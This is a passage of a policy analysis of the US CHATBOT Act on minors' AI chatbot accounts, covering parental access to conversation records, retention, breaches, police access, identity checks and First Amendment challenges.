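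COPPA doesn't protect teenagers, which leaves section 7(c), the bill's own limit on data that companies collect voluntarily in order to comply. It probably doesn't cover most conversations, because companies collect messages to answer them, not to comply with the Act. Even if it did, it would let companies keep the data for as long as compliance requires, and compliance includes showing the parent a full record. Section 7(c) would therefore limit storage only after the family account had closed.

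Other bills would do more for teenagers. According to The Washington Times (2026), COPPA 2.0 would extend COPPA's limits to ages 13 to 16 unless the teenager consents to data collection. It would also add rules on data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more data than a company needs. It would still not cover 17-year-olds.

Senator Markey's bill, which the committee approved alongside the CHATBOT Act, would cap how long a chatbot could use a minor's personal data. The substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would allow that use only within a session. A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first. A parent could extend the session to at most 30 days. The CHATBOT Act, by contrast, lets the parent choose the memory limit and sets no maximum.

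Accounts differ on whether the 30-day maximum survived the committee's vote. Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, reports that the committee preserved it over an amendment that would have removed it. Captain Compliance's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances KOSA and Children’s AI Safety Bills* says that Cruz's amendment removed the hard limits because he thought parents should be able to choose a longer period. The Senate Commerce Committee lists a Cruz amendment among those it adopted, which fits the second account better, but doesn't say what it did.

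The substitute's 30-day limit applies to what the chatbot may use to write replies, although both articles describe it as a limit on how long a chatbot may retain information. A separate clause, section 5(d), covers storage. It would restrict all handling of a minor's messages to three purposes: generating replies, testing for risks of harm and addressing those risks. Showing the messages to a parent isn't one of them. If Congress passed both bills with these provisions unchanged, the CHATBOT Act would require a company to give parents a record that the Youth AI Privacy Act arguably forbade it to keep. The company could answer that parental review addresses a risk of harm, but that argument would be weak for a child's homework questions.

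### Deleting a chat or closing an account

The April text doesn't say whether a minor with a family account could delete a conversation. A company might remove the delete button, ask the parent to approve each deletion, or hide the conversation from the child while keeping it for the parent. The last option would be the easiest to build and the worst for the child, who would think the conversation was gone. If the company let the child erase a conversation completely, the parent's record would have a gap, and the parent might not be told, because the alerts in section 5(a)(4) cover attempts to get around the six controls, not deletions.

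State privacy laws may not help a minor who wants her conversations deleted. California, for instance, lets people ask many companies to delete their personal information, but excuses a company that needs the information to meet a legal obligation. The duty to provide a full record could count as such an obligation. Under COPPA, the right to demand deletion for a child under 13 belongs to the parent.

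The bill's clearest deletion duty, in section 3(c), would apply only once, when companies close minors' existing accounts that lack the required family account or parental consent. Companies would have to delete the data "immediately" but also supply copies on request for 90 days, and CCIA says doing both may be impossible.

The conflict is real but probably manageable. The duty to delete is "subject to" the paragraph on copies, so a company could keep the data for 90 days in case someone requested a copy, then delete it. A company that preferred to delete everything on the first day might argue that providing a copy was no longer "technically feasible", which is the April text's condition for providing one. A teenager who wanted her old essays back would then lose them, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. A short amendment could require the company to keep the data for 90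 days, use it only to provide copies, and then delete it.

Section 3(c) also covers only information that the user or her parent submitted or that the company collected from them. It doesn't clearly cover the chatbot's replies, which can reveal just as much. A reply sympathising with a girl about her eating disorder still discloses the disorder after the company has erased her message.

If a parent withdrew consent and the company chose to suspend the teenager's account rather than delete it, the conversations would stay on the company's servers, and the April text sets no date for erasing them. Withdrawing consent might therefore not help a parent who objected to what the company knew about their child.

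### What the bill would add to current practice

Chatbot companies already keep a great deal. The table shows the published policies for three general-purpose services as they stood in late 2025.

| Service | If the user does nothing | If the user deletes a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | OpenAI keeps it | OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days |
| Gemini (Google), with saved activity on | Google deletes it after 18 months, unless the user picks another period | Google removes it, but can keep copies that human reviewers have seen for up to three years |
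| Copilot (Microsoft) | Microsoft keeps it for 18 months | Microsoft removes it from the user's history |

A 16-year-old who never deletes anything on ChatGPT already has a nearly complete record of their conversations, so the bill would mainly let a second person read it. The change would be larger for teenagers who delete conversations or use ChatGPT's temporary mode, which keeps a conversation out of the history and erases it within 30 days. A family account would have to turn that mode off or record the conversations held in it.

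Google would have to change more. In 2025 it saved Gemini activity by default only for adults, and when saving was off it kept conversations for up to 72 hours. Under the first reading of "full record", Google would have to store a teenager's conversations for years instead of up to 72 hours. EFF's argument that the bill would increase data collection is strongest for services with short retention periods, which also protect minors' privacy best now.

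### No security standard for the record

The April text does not require companies to encrypt the record, restrict which employees can open it, or tell families about a breach. EFF says the bill requires the records to exist but addresses none of the risks. For teenagers, that is an accurate description of the bill itself. For children under 13, the COPPA Rule requires a written security programme suited to the sensitivity of the information. The FTC can also use its general powers to treat poor security as an unfair practice, whatever the user's age, and state laws require companies to report many kinds of breach.

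Neither Cruz's published remarks on the August substitute nor the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the bill's approval mentions retaining, deleting or securing the record.

Competing bills include such standards. Hawley's GUARD Act, according to Roll Call, would limit companies to the minimum data they need and require them to protect it with measures that include industry-standard encryption. A draft House chatbot bill of 9 July, in a copy from the Consumer Federation of America (2026), would give providers a year to set up a written security programme in proportion to the chat logs they hold, and would require them to publish a summary of it. Cruz and his co-sponsors could add either provision to the CHATBOT Act without reducing what parents can see.

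### Leaks from toys and apps

The closest precedent for a breach of family accounts comes from Bondu, which sells stuffed animals that talk to children using AI. Bondu built a web portal where parents could check the conversations and staff could monitor the product. In January 2026, *Wired* reported that two security researchers had logged in with an ordinary Google account and could read other families' transcripts. Bondu confirmed that the portal had exposed more than 50,000 transcripts. The researchers also saw children's names, birth dates and relatives' names. Bondu fixed the fault within hours and said it had found no evidence that anyone else had got in.

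The fault was in the parental portal, a page where parents read what their children said. The CHATBOT Act would require this feature. The exposed transcripts covered nearly every conversation children had with the toys, except those that parents or staff had deleted by hand, so routine deletion would have made the exposure much smaller. The portal failed to check who was requesting the transcripts. This was a basic error that a security standard would give companies more reason to look for, and it doesn't show that parental portals are unusually dangerous.

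Apps for general use have leaked far more. In early 2026, *404 Media* reported that a misconfigured database had given a researcher access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that gives access to several companies' chatbots. Researchers found and reported both faults, so neither case proves that criminals read the conversations. But criminals do look for such databases. In 2017, intruders left ransom demands in the exposed customer database of CloudPets, a line of internet-connected soft toys that families had used to record more than two million voice messages.

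A family account would also add a second login to each minor's conversations. Someone who guessed a parent's reused password could read the child's conversations without breaking into the company's servers. EFF warns of both account compromise and family disputes. A company could reduce the risk of compromise by requiring a code from the parent's phone at each new login, which the April text permits but doesn't require.

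### Courts and civil litigants

Deleting a conversation offers users little protection if a court orders the company to keep it. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. The order exempted customers of ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions but covered teenagers with ordinary accounts. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already preserved.

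The court later ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names helps, but people often describe themselves in enough detail that someone who knows them could recognise them.

That case did not involve family accounts, and a court could issue a similar order for any chatbot's logs whether or not the CHATBOT Act passes. The Act would increase the number of minors' conversations stored when a court issues such an order. A deletion deadline in federal law would give a company better grounds to resist the order than a promise in its own privacy policy, though a judge might still require the company to preserve evidence.

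A parent is the more likely civil litigant. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand documents that the other side controls, and a father who can download his daughter's full record arguably controls it. In a custody dispute, the mother's lawyer could request it from him without going to the chatbot company. He could also volunteer it if his daughter had written something unflattering about her mother. A judge can exclude or seal the record, but both parents and their lawyers may have read it by then.

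### When the company is sold

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its users' conversations were among the assets it could offer to a buyer, and *TechSpot* reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block their sale. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

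That exclusion matters because children had used Character.AI heavily before it ended open-ended chat for them. But the company can exclude only the accounts it has identified as minors', so the conversations of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 may go to the buyer. The excluded data also continues to exist until somebody deletes it.

Federal bankruptcy law gives users limited protection. If a sale of personal data would breach the bankrupt company's privacy policy, the court must appoint an ombudsman to advise on privacy before approving the sale. This safeguard doesn't apply if the policy allows a transfer to a buyer, as many do.

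The April text of the CHATBOT Act has no rule on selling conversations. If it had been in force for some time, the one-time deletion in section 3(c) would have removed some minors' conversations from Character.AI before the bankruptcy. The full records of minors with family accounts would have remained. A company short of money might have found those records the most valuable, because each would be linked to a confirmed parent. Congress could require a failing company to delete minors' records before any sale, after offering each family a copy.

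### Ways to store less

The simplest remedy is to delete the record on a schedule. A teenager who sends 20 messages a day writes 36,500 in five years. A breach would expose all of them if the service kept everything, but only 600 if it deleted messages after 30 days. However, a parent who started looking late, as the mother who testified as Jane Doe did, would see only the end of what had happened. Letting parents save particular conversations would help those who were already watching. Congress could also let the parent set a time limit for the record, as the April text does for memory.

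One kind of encryption, which most large services already use, scrambles the data on their disks. This protects against a stolen disk and still lets parents read the transcripts. It wouldn't have helped Bondu's customers, because a portal that lets a stranger in as a parent also decrypts the transcript for the stranger.

A stronger design would encrypt saved conversations with a key that only the family holds. The chatbot still has to process each message unencrypted to answer it, unless it runs on the family's own device, but the company could then encrypt the conversation and keep no key. An intruder, buyer or litigant who obtained the files from the company would be unable to read them. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 that stores saved conversations in roughly this way.

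Parents would lose some convenience, and a parent who lost the key would also lose the conversations, because the company couldn't recover them. The tools for analysing the conversations would have to run on the parent's own phone or computer, which might search for "suicide" more easily than it could summarise 3,000 pages well. The company could still check each message for signs of danger as it arrived, but it couldn't go back over earlier conversations to see whether a worrying message was part of a pattern.

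The April text seems to allow this design, since it requires only that the parent can access the record. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), another bill from Curtis and Schiff, states that nothing in it requires a chatbot provider to weaken its encryption to read or disclose users' content. The April text has no similar clause, so a company might worry that an enforcer would expect it to be able to open the record itself.

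The record could also be kept on the family's devices, with the company deleting its copy once the chatbot had replied and the parent's phone had received the conversation. A breach at the company would then expose very little, and a litigant would have to ask the family for the record. But the parent would have to back up the phone, and a separated parent would need another copy on their own phone. The company would also find it harder to prove to the FTC that it had supplied a full record. If the only copy were on a shared family tablet, a teenager who knew the passcode could delete it, and the company could not restore it.

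## Whether the bill creates a federal identity and surveillance system

Conservative Ladies of America, an activist group headed by Julie Barrett, says the CHATBOT Act would create a federal identity and surveillance system. Most other critics don't go this far. EFF and Reason Foundation object mainly to what companies would collect, whereas a federal system implies that the government would run it or at least have access to it.

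### Barrett's case against app-store age checks

Barrett explained her thinking in 2025 on The Todd Herman Show, a conservative talk programme. She was discussing the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages, and the versions Texas, Louisiana and Utah passed that year. The CHATBOT Act did not exist yet, so her argument applies to it only where the bills share features.

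An app store has to confirm that the adult approving a download is the child's parent, and Barrett says both will have to provide identification. She mentions biometrics, government ID and Social Security numbers, and complains that nothing limits which of these a company can demand. She says the legislation forbids companies from selling the data but not from storing or sharing it. The host, Todd Herman, added that once perhaps a third of Americans were in such databases, it would be much easier to push everyone else into them.

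Barrett also worries that children who have to give up their identity whenever they want something will come to think "this is just the way that life works". She calls the app-store laws a gateway to digital ID, meaning electronic proof of identity that people usually carry on a phone. She cites Utah, where Republicans were already proposing to expand digital ID in 2026.

The U.S. Senate's April text of the CHATBOT Act meets some of these objections. It does not require companies to demand government ID, none of the standard consent methods requires a document from the child, and section 7(c) limits what companies may do with data they voluntarily collect to comply. Barrett also says that permission to download an app does not change anything inside the app, but a family account would change the chatbot's settings.

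Utah is a weak example of age checks leading to digital ID, because the state began testing digital driving licences in 2021, four years before it passed its app-store law. Digital IDs could instead encourage age checks, since a website loses fewer customers by asking for a digital ID once most people carry one. Barrett's point about habit is stronger, although she offers no evidence that early age checks make people more willing to identify themselves later. Under the CHATBOT Act, a 14-year-old would mostly learn that she needs an adult's permission and, if she has a family account, that the adult may be reading her chats.

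### What the April text orders

The federal government already runs an identity check for workers, called E-Verify. An employer enters a new worker's details, and the system compares them with records at the Social Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security. A worker whose details don't match can lose the job.

The April text of the CHATBOT Act contains nothing like a federal identity and surveillance system. It creates no federal database, requires no particular credential from parents or children, and doesn't tell companies to send their users' names to an agency. A company that chose to check a parent's licence number might contact a government system, because many states let approved companies compare licence details with motor-vehicle records. The state's system would then receive a query about the parent but no chatbot conversations, and the company could avoid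 sending the query by checking a payment card instead.

The bill's two studies wouldn't require companies to report on named families. Cruz's description of the substitute's crisis-referral duty, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, doesn't mention telling the police or any agency.

An older law already requires online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that makes the reports available to police. A 15-year-old who uploads a sexual picture of herself to a chatbot could already trigger such a report. The CHATBOT Act wouldn't change that duty, though companies might find more such pictures if the substitute led them to scan more of what minors send.

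The critique is strongest on the link between a person's identity and their conversations, because a family account creates that link by design. The company has to connect the parent's login to the child's account to show the record to the right adult. The identifying information in that link depends on how the parent gave consent. A text message ties the account to a phone number, and an ID check could tie it to a legal name even after the company deletes the images. The company may still hold a parent's contact details alongside the teenager's account on the consent-only route.

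Many families have already linked a chatbot account to their identity by paying with a card or registering a phone number, so the Act would change little for them. A teenager who uses a throwaway email address would lose more privacy. The bill does not require adults to link their accounts to their identities, though adults mistaken for minors might have to.

### Shared contractors and reusable IDs

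Most companies would probably hire a contractor to verify parents. If a few contractors served chatbots, games and social networks, each could learn which services a family used. The April text does not require this arrangement, but it would be cheap for companies and convenient for parents, who could prove their identity once and reuse the result.

With a reusable ID, a mother shows her documents to a provider, which puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When a chatbot company later asks for proof, she approves the request and the company checks the signature. If the company must contact the provider each time, the provider can build a list of the services she uses. If the credential gives every company the same identifying number, two companies can compare records and recognise her. Newer designs avoid both problems by proving only the holder's age, without a reusable number.

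A reusable parental credential would also need a record of who the holder's children are. Apple and Google already keep similar records in their family groups, which rely largely on what parents tell them. A contractor that combined family relationships with verified documents would hold a more reliable and more sensitive record.

Section 7(c) would restrict the reuse of identity data in only one direction. It might stop a contractor from using identity data collected for a chatbot company to verify a mother for a video game. But if the contractor had first collected her data for the game, section 7(c) wouldn't cover it, and the contractor could reuse it for the chatbot. Congress could close this gap by applying the limits to all identity data that a contractor uses for compliance, whatever its original purpose.

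Herman's figure of a third of Americans is far too high for this bill. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, which is roughly 14 million people. If each needed consent from a different parent, about 14 million adults would go through a check, or around 5 per cent of all American adults. Parents of younger children and adults mistaken for minors would add to the total, but many parents would use a method that needs no ID. A law that made app stores verify everyone would come much closer to Herman's prediction.

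### How police and agencies could get the records

If the government can demand conversations from a company, it doesn't need its own database of them. Mullin warns that the archives behind family accounts "won't be interesting only to parents".

The main federal law on such demands is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote for early email and data-storage services. Lawyers disagree about how well it fits chatbots. If it applies, investigators generally have three options:

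| Legal demand | What investigators need | What they can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, normally without a judge's approval beforehand | Name, address, phone number, login times and payment details |
| Court order under the 1986 law | Specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material | Other account records |
| Search warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause | Conversations |

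The 1986 law, read literally, lets investigators obtain some stored messages with less than a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large online companies now generally require one. OpenAI's policy also requires a warrant or its equivalent for conversations. The constitutional argument is less certain for chatbots, because the user is writing to the company's product rather than to another person.

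A family account would make it easier to use a subpoena to identify a minor. To identify an anonymous user now, police often get the account's IP address from the chatbot company, then ask the internet provider for the customer's name. When the user is a minor, that customer is usually a parent. If the chatbot company already had the parent's name, police could skip the second step.

Investigators have begun to use these powers on chatbot companies. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported what it called the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify someone from their prompts. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the operator of child-abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about two of his ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI supplied data, but the investigators identified the man by other means. OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests for user data in the second half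 of 2024 and disclosing information from 132 accounts, which are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Police can also search for everyone who typed certain words. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, police got a warrant to identify Google users who had searched for the address, which led them to three teenagers. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith. A similar search of chatbot records would cover more conversations if companies kept minors' full records for years.

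Even with a warrant requirement, police can obtain private conversations about sensitive matters. In 2022, Nebraska police used a warrant to get Facebook messages in which a 17-year-old and her mother discussed abortion pills. A teenager who discussed the pills with a chatbot would leave similar evidence.

Investigators can also get chatbot transcripts without going to the company. When the FBI searched the home of Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, it seized devices containing his conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 a federal judge ruled that attorney–client privilege didn't protect the conversations. So keeping a family's transcripts on its own devices would not protect them from a search of the house.

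With a family account, a parent could give the transcript to the police, who would need no warrant to accept it. That might help a girl whom an adult was grooming, but it might also give police evidence that a girl had bought drugs when her mother had only wanted help for her daughter. The April text has no rule on what happens to a record after a parent downloads it.

The 1986 law also lets a company volunteer information without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI faced criticism in February 2026 for not alerting police to an account it had banned months earlier, which belonged to the attacker in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Such criticism makes companies more likely to report users, and the substitute's duty to detect suicidal minors would give them more cases to consider reporting.

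Enforcement of the CHATBOT Act could expose conversations to the government. To prove that a company knew a girl was 15, the FTC or a state attorney general might need the message in which she gave her age. A parent who had complained could supply it. Otherwise the enforcer would have to demand it from the company, which might object under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986.

Section 8(b)(3) preserves the existing powers of state attorneys general to compel documents but gives them no new ones. The FTC can already demand information without suing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assessed the effects of companion chatbots on children. Federal law restricts the FTC's ability to publish confidential material it obtains this way, but lets it share the material with other law-enforcement agencies that promise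 to keep it confidential.

Section 7(c) doesn't mention government demands, and a court would be unlikely to let a company use it to refuse a valid warrant. The section's retention limit protects identity documents better, because a company can't hand over what it has deleted. To protect conversations, Congress could adopt a rule from the People-First Chatbot Act, a House bill. According to the Office of Representative Foushee (2026), that bill would stop companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant. The American Federation of Teachers supports both bills, so at least one backer of the CHATBOT Act already accepts the warrant requirement.

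### The split among conservatives

Barrett's group disagrees with some well-known conservative organisations in Washington about the CHATBOT Act. Senator John Curtis's office names the American Principles Project, the America First Policy Institute and the legislative arm of Concerned Women for America as supporters of the bill.

Some of them also support the age checks that Barrett opposes. In *Congress Should Pass a Federal Age Verification Law This Year*, Schweppe (2026) calls the App Store Accountability Act and the SCREEN Act top priorities for the American Principles Project, where he is a senior adviser. The Heritage Foundation (2025) lists the app-store bill among those that Congress should pass. Concerned Women for America also backs it, and suggests that parents' right to sue may matter more than the age check. The CHATBOT Act gives parents no such right and leaves enforcement to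 government officials, so it should appeal less to conservatives who distrust those officials.

In *Can we have online safety without total surveillance?*, published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Laidlaw (2026) describes age-verification bills as largely "a government power grab disguised as child protection". The article concerns age checks in general. The Washington Examiner's *This Republican bill could crush activism for young conservatives* warns that an app-store bill would require parental consent for young people to reach groups such as Turning Point USA and the National Rifle Association. The CHATBOT Act would not restrict ordinary campaign apps from such groups.

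Free-market groups have objected to another chatbot bill on privacy grounds. The R Street Institute's *Coalition outlines concerns over the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act*, a letter from September 2025, says Senator Husted's bill would endanger families' privacy and data security nationwide. The CHAT Act would have required companies to verify ages, so the objection applies less directly to the CHATBOT Act.

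The two camps differ mainly over whether they fear technology companies or the federal government more. Supporters see the companies as the threat to parents' authority and are willing to use federal law against them, while Barrett sees the federal mandate as another threat to that authority. But companies also monitor users without any mandate, and blocking the bill wouldn't stop that. Mind Matters (2026), a site run by the conservative Discovery Institute, calls OpenAI's age-estimation program, for example, a "silent surveillance system".

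In their published statements, the sponsors don't reply to Conservative Ladies of America and answer critics only in general terms. Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's April announcement that Congress could "put parents back in control". RealClearPolicy's *App Store Accountability Act* (2026) comes closer to a reply, but it defends the app-store bill. It denies that the bill would expand government control and cites Apple's statement that a credit card can help confirm that someone is an adult. That answers the fear of a compulsory federal ID fairly well, but it doesn't address what the government could later demand from the companies that hold the records.

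## Anonymous speech, parental consent and the First Amendment

Some critics argue that parts of the CHATBOT Act would be unconstitutional even if companies kept everyone's data safe. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, which courts have long read to include the right to receive information. Reason Foundation says adults would have to give up anonymous speech to prove that they aren't minors. EFF objects that a 17-year-old would need a parent's permission to ask an AI assistant something she could look up without permission on Wikipedia or in an online newspaper.

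The objection about adults depends on companies checking ages, which section 7(b) of the U.S. Senate's April text says they don't have to do. Section 7(b) doesn't answer the objection about teenagers, because section 4 requires a parent's consent whenever the company knows that the person opening an account is a teen, however it found out.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

When a law burdens speech, a court first decides how strong the government's reasons must be. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

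The level of scrutiny usually depends on whether the law singles out speech for its content. Courts would apply intermediate scrutiny to a city's volume cap on all concerts, but strict scrutiny to a ban on anti-war songs. A law that doesn't burden speech needs only a rational basis and almost always survives.

### Adults who want to stay anonymous

RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) argues that a person trapped in an abusive relationship or an employee facing harassment at work might not ask a chatbot for advice if they had to identify themselves first. The article is about the GUARD Act, which would make users prove their age. The CHATBOT Act wouldn't require adults to prove anything or even to open an account, so the objection applies to it only if companies start checking adults voluntarily.

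The Supreme Court protected anonymous speech in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down a ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the bill, argues that such cases don't fit chatbots. It published *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) three weeks before the bill's introduction. Thayer says courts protect anonymity because speakers fear retaliation or social ostracism, and argues that a person who talks only to a machine has little reason to fear either.

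That argument is weaker than it looks, because people also fear who might read the conversation later. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The addressees weren't speaking to anyone, but the Court thought that having to ask the government for the material would deter them from reading it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illegal drug has a similar reason to care whether the account carries a legal name, since police can get the conversation with a warrant.

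The leading case on age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the material on the site was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6 to 3 under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do it, so the burden on adults was only incidental. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny.

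The decision makes it harder to argue that adults have a right never to prove their age online. But it rested on Texas' power to keep pornography from minors altogether, and no legislature has a similar power over most of what a chatbot tells a 16-year-old. Thayer reads the decision more broadly, as letting governments regulate a digital service as they would its physical equivalent. He concedes that lawmakers would first have to identify an existing power, and suggests their power to protect children from unfair or deceptive business practices. That power would support action against a chatbot that posed as a therapist, but it is a less natural basis for checking the age of everyone who uses a chatbot for routine tasks such as making a spreadsheet.

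Because the CHATBOT Act disclaims age verification, the government could argue that companies chose to make any checks themselves, and that the First Amendment restricts only the government. That defence is incomplete. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents. The ordinance didn't ban lawful books, but the Court expected cautious sellers to stock only what they had inspected. Critics of the CHATBOT Act make a similar argument about cautious companies. The comparison is weakened because the bill requires knowledge, which the Los Angeles ordinance did not. Implied knowledge falls somewhere between actual knowledge and none, and the outcome would probably depend on how many companies had begun to check adults.

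### Teenagers who need permission

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the Supreme Court precedent that best supports EFF. California had banned the sale of violent video games to anyone under 18, though a parent could still buy one for a child. The Court struck down the law 7 to 2. It applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out violent content, and it found the evidence of harm weak. The industry's own age ratings already helped parents choose games.

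California also argued that it was supporting parents' authority. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, doubted that a state could do this by punishing anyone who conveyed protected speech to a child without a parent's prior approval. He wrote that the same theory would let a state forbid a teenager to attend a political rally without written permission. He also noted that the law restricted children whose parents didn't mind the games.

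The CHATBOT Act has the same feature, since a teenager whose parents don't care about chatbots would still need one of them to complete the consent process. But its April text applies whatever the teenager wants to discuss, so the main reason for strict scrutiny in *Brown* is missing. The evidence of harm is also more direct than California's, since several families blame a named chatbot for a child's death. A teenager without consent could still read the same facts elsewhere or use a chatbot that needs no account.

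Thayer defends parental controls by quoting Justice Thomas's statement that the founding generation expected speech to reach children only through their parents. Thayer doesn't mention that the quote comes from Thomas's dissent in *Brown*, which no other justice joined. Thayer's better argument is that the Court has since become more receptive to this kind of historical reasoning, as Thomas's majority opinion in *Paxton* suggests.

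Thayer also cites decisions on parents' right to direct their children's upbringing, but these protected parents from the government. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), for example, the Court struck down an Oregon law that forced parents to send their children to public schools. EFF could use the same principle against the bill, since it allows children under 13 access only through a family account.

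Some of Thayer's comparisons are also doubtful. He lists libraries, where he says parents have the right to decide what suits their own family. They do, but no federal law requires librarians to get a parent's permission before a 15-year-old reads a book. Custodial accounts are a closer comparison. Children need them to hold shares because minors generally can't make binding contracts, and opening a chatbot account also involves accepting a contract.

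Supporters can also cite COPPA, the 1998 law that requires parental consent for the collection of younger children's data. No court has struck that requirement down. The CHATBOT Act uses COPPA's definition of consent, so the government could present the new rule as a modest extension of the existing one.

COPPA regulates data collection, so a website can show a 10-year-old an article without involving her parents as long as it doesn't collect her personal information. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent before a teenager could open an account, even if the company collected almost nothing. The difference is smaller in practice, because opening an account nearly always means giving an email address or phone number. COPPA's survival is also little evidence that a consent requirement for older teenagers would be constitutional, because their speech rights are stronger than those of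 an 8-year-old.

EFF adds that many services, including Instagram, Spotify and WordPress, refuse children under 13 because COPPA is so hard to comply with. If chatbot companies responded to the CHATBOT Act the same way, teenagers would lose access even if their parents consented, and a court might count that lost speech against the law.

### Recent rulings on state consent laws

In 2025 a federal judge in Georgia wrote that courts had blocked nearly all the state laws of this kind that NetChoice, a technology trade group, had challenged. Appeals courts have since been more favorable to these laws.

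| State law | Who needs a parent's consent | Latest ruling | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, app stores | Under-18s, for most downloads | Supreme Court, July 2026: left the law in force | Litigation continues in the lower courts |
| Ohio, social media | Under-16s | Sixth Circuit, June 2026: rejected the challenge | NetChoice plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case |
| Georgia, social media | Under-16s | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026: rejected the challenge for lack of evidence | NetChoice could try again with more evidence |
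| Florida, social media | 14- and 15-year-olds; younger children can't have accounts | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026: lifted a preliminary block | Florida can enforce the law |
| Tennessee, social media | Under-18s | Appeals court, August 2026: revived NetChoice's request to block the law | NetChoice can seek an order again |

The Texas law, like the CHATBOT Act, covers everyone under 18. App stores must verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads most apps, presumably including chatbots. A district judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law in December 2025. The Fifth Circuit lifted the block while the case continues, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). It reasoned that downloading even a free app is a commercial transaction, because the user gives up personal data in exchange and has to accept the terms of service, so intermediate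 scrutiny applied at most. Two of the three judges adopted that reasoning, and the third agreed only with the result.

CCIA's *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to restore the block. The Court refused on 6 July without explanation. NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) calls the refusal a tentative signal in the law's favour, though not a ruling that the law is constitutional.

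If the Fifth Circuit's reasoning survives, the government could apply it to a teenager who signs up for a chatbot, since she also accepts terms and provides data. The argument would be stronger for the CHATBOT Act because, unlike the Texas law, the Act doesn't require age checks. The reasoning fits the family account less well, because the Texas law concerns consent to downloads, in-app purchases and significant changes to an app, whereas a family account controls how long a minor can talk to the chatbot and lets a parent read the conversations.

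The Ohio law works more like the CHATBOT Act. The duties listed in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) include getting verifiable parental consent, confirming it by letter or telephone, and refusing access without it. They don't include an express duty to check every user's age. NetChoice still argued that the law made all Ohioans hand sensitive data to age-verification services before they could speak online, according to *6th Circuit Backs Ban on Ohio Minors Using Social Media* (2026) in Reason, a magazine published by Reason Foundation. Critics make much the same argument about the CHATBOT Act.

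Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, treated the law as content-based and applied strict scrutiny but found it narrowly tailored to protecting children, according to the law blog Internet Cases. The Associated Press (2026) quotes him as calling parental consent a "marginal burden" aimed at children who accept exploitative terms without supervision. He also held that NetChoice couldn't assert the rights of young users because its members profit from keeping them online.

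This is the best precedent the bill's supporters have, but it may not last. Judge Alice Batchelder wrote separately to agree only with the outcome, and the third judge dissented, so the lead opinion's reasoning lacks a majority. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the decision an unusual setback for NetChoice, which won a similar case in June. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported in October that the group had previewed its petition to the Supreme Court. The Ohio law also stops at 16, so a court that accepted it could still reject a consent rule for 17-year-olds.

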